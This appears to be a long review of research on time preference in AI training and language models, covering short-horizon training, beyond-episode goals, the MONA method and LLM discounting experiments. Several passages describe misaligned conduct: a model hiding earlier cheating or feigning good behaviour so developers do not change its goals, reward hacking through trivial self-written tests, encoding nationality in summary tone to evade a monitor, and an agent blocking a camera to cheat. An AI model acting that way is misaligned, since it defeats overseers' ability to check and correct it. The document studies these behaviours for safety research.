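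Turns, like tokens, have no fixed duration. Waiting overnight for a calculation may count as one turn, and so may reading a file in under a second.

If a grader preferred the pension advice, training would make that advice more likely. This effect would come from the grader's preferences, so it would happen even at γ = 1. In principle, a model trained to finish quickly might also become less patient about money, but none of the experiments above tested this.

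*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training a model with different amounts of discounting for different instructions, such as heavy discounting for "Work as quickly as possible" and light discounting for "Take as much time as needed." A model trained this way would learn how long to work on a request, but it would not necessarily learn anything about calendar time, such as how much to value a payment in ten years.

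A model's preferences about days and years must therefore come from another source. They may come from pretraining text about saving, borrowing and waiting, or from the judgments of the people who score the model's replies. Some human-like patterns may also come from learning to calculate with numbers, even without any text about human choices.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tested the third possibility in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024). They trained a language model with about 10 million parameters on a million equations. The equations added or subtracted products such as 0.5 × 100, in which a probability or a discount factor multiplies an amount. The training data contained no ordinary text or human decisions.

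The researchers varied the distribution of the numbers in the equations. In the "ecological" version, the numbers followed patterns from everyday life. Small amounts were much more common than large ones, as in payments from UK bank accounts, and probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. In the uniform version, all values in the range were equally likely. The researchers also scrambled the signs of the answers in a copy of each version, so that the model could not learn to calculate correctly.

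The researchers then presented the model with choices that people had made in earlier experiments. They expressed a choice between $80 in 30 days and $13 now as a calculation with 80 × 0.99³⁰ and 13. They recorded the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers in its final layer that represent the problem, and used them in a regression to predict how often people chose each option.

The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained, in a dataset of 221 people and another of 12,906:

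| Basis for the prediction | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, ecological numbers | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Arithmetic model, uniform numbers | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Arithmetic model, ecological numbers, scrambled answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Arithmetic model before training | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Embeddings from Llama 3, given the choices as text | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Neural network trained on the human choices | 60.6% | 94.0% |
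| Hyperbolic discounting | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| Discounted value at a fixed rate | 41.7% | 26.1% |

The arithmetic model did about as well as Llama 3, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, and much better than hyperbolic discounting. But the comparison with hyperbolic discounting is uneven because the regression had far more freedom to fit the data. It could use three embeddings of 320 numbers each, while a hyperbolic curve has one parameter for patience.

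Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested predictions on choices they had left out of the fitting. The model trained on ecological numbers still explained 57% of the variation in the smaller dataset and 84% in the larger one. However, the untrained model now explained 50% in the larger dataset. Much of the predictive power on that dataset apparently came from how the regression used the numbers in the question, without any learned arithmetic.

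The distribution of numbers in training mattered less than the idea of an ecological source suggests. Training on uniformly distributed numbers gave scores of 57% and 82% on the left-out choices, nearly the same as training on ecological ones. When the researchers varied the distributions further, amounts even more concentrated at the low end than the bank payments gave the best predictions for the larger dataset. Scrambling the correct answers made more difference, reducing the score on the larger dataset from 84% to 68%.

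The embeddings also had a pattern that resembled human discounting. The researchers gave the model discount factors from 0.99⁰ to 0.99³⁰, reduced each embedding to a single number and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. The best fit was a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.08, which is within the typical human range of 0.01 to 0.1. This value is weak evidence of human-like patience, though, because the rescaling stretches the results over the same range however steeply the original discount factors fall. The curve's shape is more interesting, because the model received exponential discount factors but represented them along a roughly hyperbolic curve.

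This suggests that learning arithmetic can produce representations useful for predicting human choices, even without human text. The result does not explain where a preference for sooner rewards comes from, because the researchers supplied the discounting. They chose a factor of 0.85 per year, which they treated as equivalent to 0.99 per day. The daily equivalent is about 0.9996, and 0.99 per day would leave less than 3% of a reward's value after a year. The arithmetic model also never chose between the options. The regression that turned its embeddings into predictions was fitted to human choices.

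This last step made a large difference for Llama 3. Its embeddings explained 66.5% and 98% of the variation in people's choices. When the researchers asked it to choose between the same options, the probabilities it gave to its answers explained only 4% and 3%. A model can therefore contain the information needed to predict human patience without making similar choices itself, so measuring its patience requires testing what it chooses.

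## Does training on a short horizon produce an agent that cares only about the short term?

Training on a short horizon does not necessarily produce an agent that cares only about the short term. An agent trained on short delays has to make the right choices only about short delays, and agents with very different attitudes to the long term can all do that. In one experiment, agents trained to maximize only their next reward learned to give up some of that reward for a larger one later. In another, one-step training prevented harmful strategies that take several steps. However, such training would not remove long-term aims that a model had picked up elsewhere.

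### Many time preferences fit the same training

Suppose every training episode offers an agent a reward of 1 now or 2 after 5 steps, and training reinforces waiting. An exponential discounter waits if 2γ⁵ is more than 1, which is true for every γ above about 0.87. A test then offers 1 now or 2 after 50 steps. Waiting now requires a γ above about 0.986. The table shows what some agents that all wait in training would do in the test:

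| What the agent learned | Value of 2 after 5 steps | Value of 2 after 50 steps | Choice in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 | takes the 1 |
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.99 | 1.90 | 1.21 | waits |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 0.1 per step | 1.33 | 0.33 | takes the 1 |
| Equal weight for 10 steps, then none | 2 | 0 | takes the 1 |
| "Pick the larger number" | no discounting | no discounting | waits |

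If the designer trained with γ = 0.9, only the agent in the top row discounts the way the training algorithm did. But all five agents earned the same reward, so reward alone would not have led training to favour that agent over the others.

More varied training narrows the possibilities. At γ = 0.9, the 2 is worth a wait of 6 steps but not 7. An exponential discounter that has learned both choices must have a γ between about 0.891 and 0.906. But a hyperbolic discounter with k between 1/7 and 1/6 makes the same two choices. If a test offers 1 now or 10 after 50 steps, the exponential agent values the 10 at no more than 0.07 and takes the 1. The hyperbolic agent values it at more than 1.07 and waits.

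We also don't know how much a trained agent values each outcome. If it gives up a reward of 1 for an item 5 steps away, it may value the item at 2 and have a γ of 0.9, or value it at 40 and have a γ of 0.5. Inverse reinforcement learning methods are designed to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, and many assume a known discount factor. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) instead considers every pair of reward function and discount factor that would make the observed behaviour optimal, and argues that an algorithm should infer the two together.

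They also proved a bound suggesting that, when data is scarce, assuming a lower discount factor than the agent's true one can reproduce its behaviour better. As in planning with an imperfect model, a lower discount factor reduces overfitting. So the discount factor that best predicts an agent's choices may not be the agent's own.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents whose objective combines reward with a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Such an agent's behaviour in one environment does not determine its reward function, but its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines it up to a constant. A researcher cannot set the discount factor of an already trained network, and so would have to vary the environment.

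Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour is harder if the agent may not discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. An observer who assumed exponential discounting might conclude that the agent enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, an observer cannot work out from a non-exponential discounter's behaviour which policy would be best for it.

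### Do goals come with an end date?

Goals that extend past the end of the episode can fit a training run. Carlsmith gives arguments for and against expecting training to produce such goals.

One argument for expecting short-horizon training to produce goals that extend past the training horizon is that goals usually have no time limit. Suppose a developer gives a model five minutes for each maths problem. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for the model to learn, and a solution in the sixth minute would still satisfy it. Making the model indifferent to everything after the fifth minute would take extra work.

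On the other hand, training penalizes such a goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. Carlsmith imagines the model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. The letter earns no reward, so training makes such behaviour less likely. But this only happens when pursuing the long-term goal means giving up reward in the episode. With most maths problems, working on the problem straight away serves both the five-minute goal and the unlimited one.

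A developer can create these trade-offs deliberately. If a model may have learned to want gold coins over all time, the developer can offer it a chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode, then train it not to accept. Carlsmith thinks this could work well on a model that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A model that does understand might refuse the trade to keep its goal, which is the same choice a model that cares only about the episode would make.

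Even without such tests, a model that thinks about the distant future uses effort that could have earned reward, so training may gradually remove the habit. Whether training removes it reliably depends on how closely it selects for the highest reward.

Carlsmith defines an episode in calendar time, which a model may have no reason to track during training. It may learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens. In training, 100 clicks might take ten minutes, but in a slower task they might take months. Carlsmith sees this mismatch as a reason to expect goals that extend past the episode.

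A beyond-episode goal does not require much patience. A model that gave each day half the weight of the day before would be extremely impatient by human standards. But if its training episodes lasted five minutes, it would still care a lot about what happened after an episode ended.

The argument that longer episodes increase the risk is fairly weak. If episodes last a month, training can penalize a model for ignoring consequences three weeks away, but it gives the model no direct reason to care about the next century. Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. The model would have more practice thinking about long-term consequences and would know more about them, so it would have to change less to pursue a long-term goal.

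Developers sometimes want a model to pursue a goal that extends beyond the training episode. A company that wants a model to maximize yearly profit cannot wait a year to score each training attempt. It could reward the model for actions that a supervisor expects to be profitable in the long run, but the model might learn to impress the supervisor rather than pursue profit. If it did learn a long-term goal, the supervisor's predictions might be too rough to distinguish the intended goal from a harmful one. For example, the supervisor might foresee the profit but not the damage to other people.

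Training might also lengthen a model's goal because the longer goal earns more reward. A model with a long-term goal could have a reason to score well in training, so that its developers don't change the goal. Carlsmith doubts that training would easily find this solution, because training changes a network in small steps and each step has to increase the reward. A slightly longer horizon may not give the model any reason to protect its goal. Similarly, no tiny change to the brain of someone who mainly wants to spend time with their family would make them devote themselves to the far future. But Carlsmith warns that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as people's doubts about the evolution of the eye showed.

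A system might instead aim at reward itself, either only in the current episode or in every episode that uses the same network. The wider aim may be natural for a language model, because people usually write about an AI model as a single thing, however many copies are running. If episodes don't affect one another, the two aims lead to nearly the same actions, so training does little to favour either.

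If episodes affect one another, a model with the wider aim can earn less reward. For example, a developer may reward a model for honestly reporting whether it cheated in an earlier episode. A model that wanted reward in all episodes might hide the cheating to keep the developer from closing the loophole, and so lose the reward for honesty. Training would then push it towards the narrower aim, which may require only a small change in what it counts as itself. Alternatively, the model might learn to report honestly for now to protect the wider aim. This requires a good understanding of training and consistent self-restraint, so models that lack these abilities seem more likely to end up with the narrower aim.

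### Short-sighted learners that cooperate with their future selves

These arguments assume that we know which consequences training rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a designer can be wrong about this even at γ = 0, where only the next reward is supposed to count. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their version, the agent plays against its own previous action:

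| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more now and 1 less on the next step, whatever it did last time. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation therefore has the higher discounted return if γ is above 1/2, and defection does if γ is below 1/2.

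Krueger and colleagues trained agents with a simple policy gradient method and γ = 0. The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. As expected, the agents learned to defect almost always.

The researchers then added population-based training, which developers use to tune learning settings such as the size of each update. It trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies the settings. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, and the selection score counted only the reward on the last step of each interval. Yet many agents learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

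The researchers proposed two mechanisms. One is that selection operates over a longer horizon than the individual learners do. Agents that cooperate throughout an interval tend to have higher rewards at the end of it, so they survive and get copied. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second policy gradient learner, which adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

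But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so a longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is a correlation between an agent's present and past actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step, which raises its present reward. The algorithm then credits the present action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

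For example, suppose five agents are cooperating and earning 0, and agent A switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the algorithm copies it over one of the others, agent B. On the next step, B defects for the first time and earns 1/2, while A defects for the second time and earns −1/2. A is now the worst agent, so the algorithm replaces it with a copy of B, which also defects. From then on, both earn −1/2 for defecting again, while the three cooperators earn 0, so the algorithm replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators and defection dies out.

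Krueger and colleagues tested this mechanism separately using Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action and usually chooses the one with the higher estimate. They set γ = 0 and made the agent act randomly 10% of the time. If the agent's previous action were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that keeps repeating its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, which gives −1/2. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting.

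In 3 of 5 runs, the agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs that included these five, 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. However, the researchers had to give each agent an artificial memory of defecting after a defection, and start the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this help, Q-learning always led to defection. The Q-learning result shows that the correlation can mislead a learner, but population-based training is the more realistic concern because it needed no such help.

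The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the game at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever agent arrives next, so cooperators no longer have an advantage over their rivals. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to its original level in most settings, although it stayed as high as 20% with ten agents and one-step intervals. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

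In a simulated news service, a network predicted which articles users would click, and the article it ranked first changed both users' interests and how often they returned. The network could therefore improve its accuracy by making its users more predictable. Population-based training increased accuracy, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. The remedy, context swapping, did not noticeably reduce these changes. Because the simulation was designed so that recommendations changed users, it shows that the choice of training method can increase such effects, but not how large they are in real services.

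The selection process rewarded cooperation in the game, so cooperation is not evidence of a goal that extends beyond what training rewards. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode was longer than the designers' setting of γ = 0 implied. Something similar could happen outside the laboratory if a developer trained several models on short tasks and kept the one with the best results over a month.

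### Practising on near goals and reaching distant ones

An agent may also learn skills on short tasks that let it complete much longer ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) examines when an agent trained to reach only nearby target states can also reach distant ones.

For Myers and colleagues, the answer depends on how the agent represents distance. Suppose it chooses actions using a learned measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another. The measure must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct trip is never longer than a trip through some other point. It doesn't have to be symmetric, since climbing a hill may take longer than descending it. The agent can then take the same action towards a distant target as towards a waypoint on the best route there. Myers and colleagues proved that if such an agent acts optimally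 for all targets within some distance, it also does so for targets twice as far away. Repeating the argument extends the result to four times the distance, then eight, and so on.

The proof assumes that the agent has mastered every short trip from every possible starting point. In practice, each doubling of distance introduces some error. The researchers therefore measured η, the share of an agent's success rate that remains when the target is twice as far away. In a simple navigation task, the best method had an η of about 0.8. If η stayed at that level, an agent that always reached targets at one distance would reach about half of the targets eight times as far away.

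They then trained simulated four-legged robots on targets up to 10 metres away and tested them on more distant ones. Some methods generalised to the longer distances much better than others, but none did so perfectly. In a maze and with a simulated humanoid, they again trained on targets within 10 metres, then tested on targets up to 50 metres away. A network designed to satisfy the triangle inequality kept more of its success at longer distances than a standard network did.

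Training on distant targets can make an agent worse at reaching near ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained agents on recorded behaviour, using later states in each recording as targets. In the tests, a perfect planner gave the agents only nearby targets, each a fixed distance away. Agents that learned by imitating the recorded actions did much worse if their training had included more distant targets. Reinforcement learning reduced the problem but did not remove it.

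Zhou and colleagues attribute this to distant targets containing less information about the next action. For example, a robot can put three objects in place in six orders. The final arrangement does not show which object it moved first, but the state a few steps later probably does. An agent trained mainly on final arrangements may learn to ignore its target and rely on the current state. In tests, small changes to the target had less effect on these agents' actions, even when the target was near. Performance improved when the researchers used agents trained on near targets to teach agents trained on distant ones.

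These experiments measured ability, not time preference. Each agent tried to reach a given target, and none had to choose between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. An agent that can cross 50 metres after training on 10 might still prefer the nearer of two rewards. The results do mean that a system trained on short tasks may be able to carry out long plans.

### One-step training as a safety measure

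A developer worried that long-term strategies can be dangerous might try to prevent them by rewarding only the immediate consequences of each action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They wanted to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

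Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for later rewards, so it can reinforce the first step of a scheme that is rewarded at the end. MONA gives each action credit only for its own reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a score to that reward, based on how helpful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must base this score on a prediction, not on what happens later.

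Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the programming task, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. On a list-sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

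The second task was to assess loan applications without considering nationality. A model summarized each application, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application using only its own summary. By design, nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

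The ordinary model did better than that, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively, then to use the tone of the summary in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

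In the third setting, an agent pushes boxes around a small grid. Its designers want it to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. The researchers varied the horizon, which is the number of steps of reward that training took into account. With an accurate overseer, one-step training produced the intended behaviour, and the agent began to block the camera as the horizon grew. With a less accurate overseer, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent learned to cheat only at longer horizons. In practice, a developer would not know how many steps a harmful strategy takes.

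*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from Google DeepMind's released data on neural networks trained on the grid task. The networks cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the accurate overseer with a learned one. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

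MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a separate, fixed model and checking whether that model made the right decision. The training was still one-step, but the summaries again revealed nationality through their tone. Each score now depended on the summary's later effect, so the agent could learn the strategy without credit passing back from the second step.

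One-step training can also produce an agent that looks patient. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval score equals the future reward that the best long-term policy would earn, one-step training finds a policy that performs as well as that one over the long term. In the choice between 1 now and 2 later, the overseer would give waiting an immediate score of 2, so an agent trained with γ = 0 would wait, whether the delay was 5 steps or 50. An observer might infer that the agent cared about the future, although training had rewarded it only for the present step.

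A shorter horizon does not always mean less risk. Farquhar and colleagues describe a decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the path with the best total return, 91, while a two-step agent takes a path that returns −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could set up a long scheme by accident if the preparatory steps happened to earn reward themselves. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such schemes.

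The experiments tested what agents learned to do in particular tasks, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. The experiments did not test the trained models on new choices between present and future rewards, so the results don't show whether MONA makes a model's time preferences more short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that MONA only removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, so a model that had acquired a "character" with aims of its own might still pursue them over many steps.

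## How patient are language models when asked to choose between sooner and later rewards?

Some studies have found language models less patient than people, and others have found them more patient. These findings may both be right, because the studies used different sums and procedures and compared the models with different groups of people. More fundamentally, many models do not demand more money for a longer wait, so a discount rate fitted to their answers does not measure patience.

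All of this evidence concerns stated preferences. The model chooses between imaginary sums, and no payment ever arrives.

### Ways of measuring patience

Kris Kirby and colleagues developed the Monetary Choice Questionnaire for people. Each of its 27 questions offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later. One offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and another offers $20 today or $55 in 7 days. Under hyperbolic discounting, the two options are equally good for someone whose discount rate is

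k = (later amount / sooner amount − 1) / delay in days

This gives k = 0.00016 for the first question and k = 0.25 for the second. Someone who waits for the $55 in the second question must have a k below 0.25. To score the questionnaire, a researcher tries many values of k, counts how many of the 27 answers match each one, and picks the value that matches the most answers. The consistency score is the share of answers that match the chosen value.

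Because the amounts are fixed, the questionnaire can only narrow k to a range between the values that neighboring questions test. Adjusting the later amount in each question until the answer changes is more exact. Each question then gives its own estimate of k, and these estimates should be about the same if the chooser has a single hyperbolic discount rate.

Researchers can also ask about many combinations of amount and delay and fit a curve to the choices. The indifference point for each delay is the amount at which the model picks the later option half the time. A language model can answer the same question a hundred times without remembering its earlier answers, which a person cannot do. Combining the answers smooths out random variation, but it can also hide how much the answers varied.

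A quicker design describes a list of choices and asks only where the model would switch. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this design with eight questions about sums of around 20 cents. The discount factors it could infer ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. The highest matches a choice between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Someone who discounted at that rate would value a dollar in a year at only 51 cents, so this design cannot identify a very patient model.

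### The estimates

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked models to choose between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum now. They asked each question 100 times and fitted a hyperbolic curve to the points where models switched between the two options. Models first had to pass a competence test by valuing the $1,000 less as the delay grew and preferring some money later to nothing now. Of the nine models, only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. Four of the others, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, sometimes chose $0 now over money later.

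All three models that passed discounted more steeply than people. The curve explained 99% of the variation for GPT-4 and 97% for GPT-4 Turbo, but only 57% for Gemini, so a single rate describes Gemini's answers poorly. All nine models are long out of date.

GPT-3.5 Turbo failed that test, but it had looked both patient and consistent in a 2023 experiment described in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025). The researchers gave it 100 points to divide between a payment now and a payment later, and varied how much money a point was worth at each date. A patient chooser puts points into the later payment even when the extra return is small. The researchers estimated that the model was more patient than a representative sample of 347 Americans.

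The model's choices also came closer than people's to maximizing a single, stable utility function. They became substantially less consistent when the model had to pick one of 11 preset divisions of the points. Ross and colleagues offered only two options at a time, which may partly explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo did so badly in their test.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. They found GPT-4o's indifference point for each delay and converted it into a discount weight. The weights followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. They left models with inconsistent curves out of their main analysis and did not ask people the same questions.

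They inferred from the hyperbolic shape that models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone does not show this. A hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays, but if the discount rate k is large, the curve has already fallen very low by then. A dollar in five years is worth 26 cents today at k = 0.0016 per day and 4 cents at k = 0.013 per day.

GPT-4o's smooth curve also came from combining many answers. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single switching point, its answers to the same question varied so much that the researchers compared it to a random number generator.

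Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's questionnaire to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to a Claude and a Gemini model. They told the Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The estimated discount rate was k = 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of the other three, with consistency scores of 89% and 93%. Kirby and colleagues had found k = 0.013 for people who did not use drugs, which is five to eight times as high. The questionnaire can produce only certain values of k, so the three models with the same estimate may still have differed in patience.

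The researchers then adjusted the later amounts for the two Qwen models, offering up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on 26 of the 27 questions. Its median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human figure. Its k varied widely between questions, reaching 0.657 on one.

Qwen3-8B's median k of 0.057 is weak evidence of how patient the model is, because it comes from only the 8 questions on which the model's answer flipped. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing flip as a sign of extreme impatience, meaning that the model took the immediate sum even when the later one was 20 times as large. But a model that would wait even for an equal sum never flips either. Qwen3-8B's questionnaire score of 0.0016 means that it chose to wait on most of the original questions. In another condition, where it played a different persona and reasoned before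 answering, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take $54 immediately.

Even for Qwen3-4B, the comparison with people is uneven, because the human figure of 0.013 came from the questionnaire. People, too, might give different results if a researcher adjusted the amounts.

The same researchers gave newer models an investment decision between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the larger sum was $100,000, waiting was the better choice for anyone with a yearly discount rate below about 18%. Claude Opus 4.7 chose to wait in 26 of 32 versions of this question, and GPT-5.4 in 20. Both always waited for $300,000 or more. These answers suggest considerable patience, though a model may treat an investment question as a request for the highest return.

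### Patient compared with whom?

The table shows what a dollar at each date is worth today, in cents, under two of the hyperbolic rates above and two compound yearly rates:

| Discounting | In 30 days | In 1 year | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.0016 per day (three of the models) | 95 | 63 | 15 |
| k = 0.013 per day (Kirby's participants) | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| 200% a year | 91 | 33 | 0.002 |
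| 5% a year | almost 100 | 95 | 61 |

A model with k = 0.0016 is much more patient than Kirby's participants, but it would still choose $100 today over anything less than $158 in a year. A savings account that pays 5% would turn $100 into $105 in that time, so by that standard the model is very impatient. Ross and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rational discount rate, because the right one depends on economic conditions such as interest rates.

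The ranking can also change with the delay. Someone with a yearly discount rate of 200% is more patient than Kirby's participants over one year but far less patient over ten. The two curves cross at a little over two years, so a claim that models are "more patient than people" needs to specify the delay.

The human figures come from very different experiments. Ross and colleagues took theirs from a 1991 study by Howard Rachlin and colleagues, which used $1,000. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took theirs from the comparison group in Kirby's study of heroin users, which used sums below $100. People generally discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so the same people would probably have looked more patient in Rachlin's experiment than in Kirby's. A model could therefore be less patient than Rachlin's participants but more patient than Kirby's comparison group.

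Results differ between human studies. The median answer in Thaler's 1981 study implies that a dollar received in a year is worth 30 cents now, nearly twice its value to Kirby's participants.

The experiment Chen and Liu describe avoids this problem because the people and the model did the same task in the same study. But it tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it cannot settle the question for current models.

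### When a longer wait does not require more money

A discount rate assumes that the chooser dislikes delay and likes money. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' choices fit this assumption. They varied the delay, up to 180 days, and the premium, which is how much larger the later sum is in percentage terms. They then fitted the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

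where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For someone who discounts the future, b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive. The premium needed for a 50% chance of waiting should then rise with the delay.

Most of the models did not show this pattern, even though several reasoned before answering. For Qwen3-4B, longer delays required a smaller premium. Among the Qwen, Llama and Olmo models in the study, Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern most clearly.

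Qwen3-4B scored k = 0.0025 on Kirby's questionnaire, with 89% consistency. It gave one-word answers there, whereas it reasoned first in the main test by Tak and colleagues. The questionnaire could also give a consistent score to a model that ignored delay. The questionnaire pairs larger premiums with shorter delays, so ranking the questions by k gives almost the same order as ranking them by premium alone. A model that waited whenever the later sum was at least 15% larger, whatever the delay, would score k = 0.0016 with perfect consistency. Three of the four models received that score, but the score doesn't show whether they used such a rule.

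A fitted discount rate is therefore meaningful only if the model's choices respond in the right direction to delay and premium separately. The rate then fairly summarizes how the model answers that kind of question. Otherwise, the fitting procedure still returns a number, but it does not predict what the model would choose at another delay.

This also limits how far the earlier estimates generalize to language models as a whole. Ross and colleagues excluded six of their nine models, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded those with inconsistent curves, so the remaining rates describe the models that behaved most like discounters.

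### What a hyperbolic curve shows

A model whose answers follow a hyperbolic curve, as GPT-4o's did, may be imitating people rather than expressing a preference of its own. Language models learn from text that includes many human choices about time, and probably the published experiments too. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original studies but could not rule out that models were repeating memorized answers. If a model simply predicted what a typical person would say, its answers would form a human-looking curve, however it behaved when it had to wait for something itself.

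The curve could also come from errors in a difficult comparison. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) studied this possibility in people. Most people cannot easily say what $80 in two years is worth to them today, and if they approximate, their answers may vary too little with the length of the delay.

Suppose someone means to discount by 4% a month. To them, $50 in one month is worth $48, and $50 in twelve months is worth about $30.60. If they find this hard to work out and give answers closer to the middle, such as $45 and $35, they will appear to discount by 10% a month over the short delay and by about 3% a month over the long one. Their answers will then fit the hyperbolic pattern, even though they meant to use the same rate for both delays.

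To test the idea, the researchers removed time from the problem. In this "atemporal mirror", participants valued a sum such as $50 that would shrink by 4% twelve times and then be paid immediately. Nobody had to wait, so patience could not affect the answer. Participants still produced the hyperbolic pattern, about as strongly as in choices that involved real delays. The people who discounted most in one task also tended to discount most in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

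Participants who gave different answers when a question was repeated, or who were unsure of their answers, also made more hyperbolic choices. Describing the payments and delays in a more complicated way made choices more hyperbolic too. Enke and colleagues attribute 85% of the decline in impatience at longer delays to errors of this kind.

Something similar could happen in a language model. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic model represented exponential discount factors along a roughly hyperbolic curve. Models also make the kind of inconsistent choices that went with hyperbolic answers in people. A direct test would give a language model both delayed payments and atemporal mirrors. If both produced the same discount curve, the model's hyperbolic discounting would probably be a calculation error. None of the studies above ran this test.

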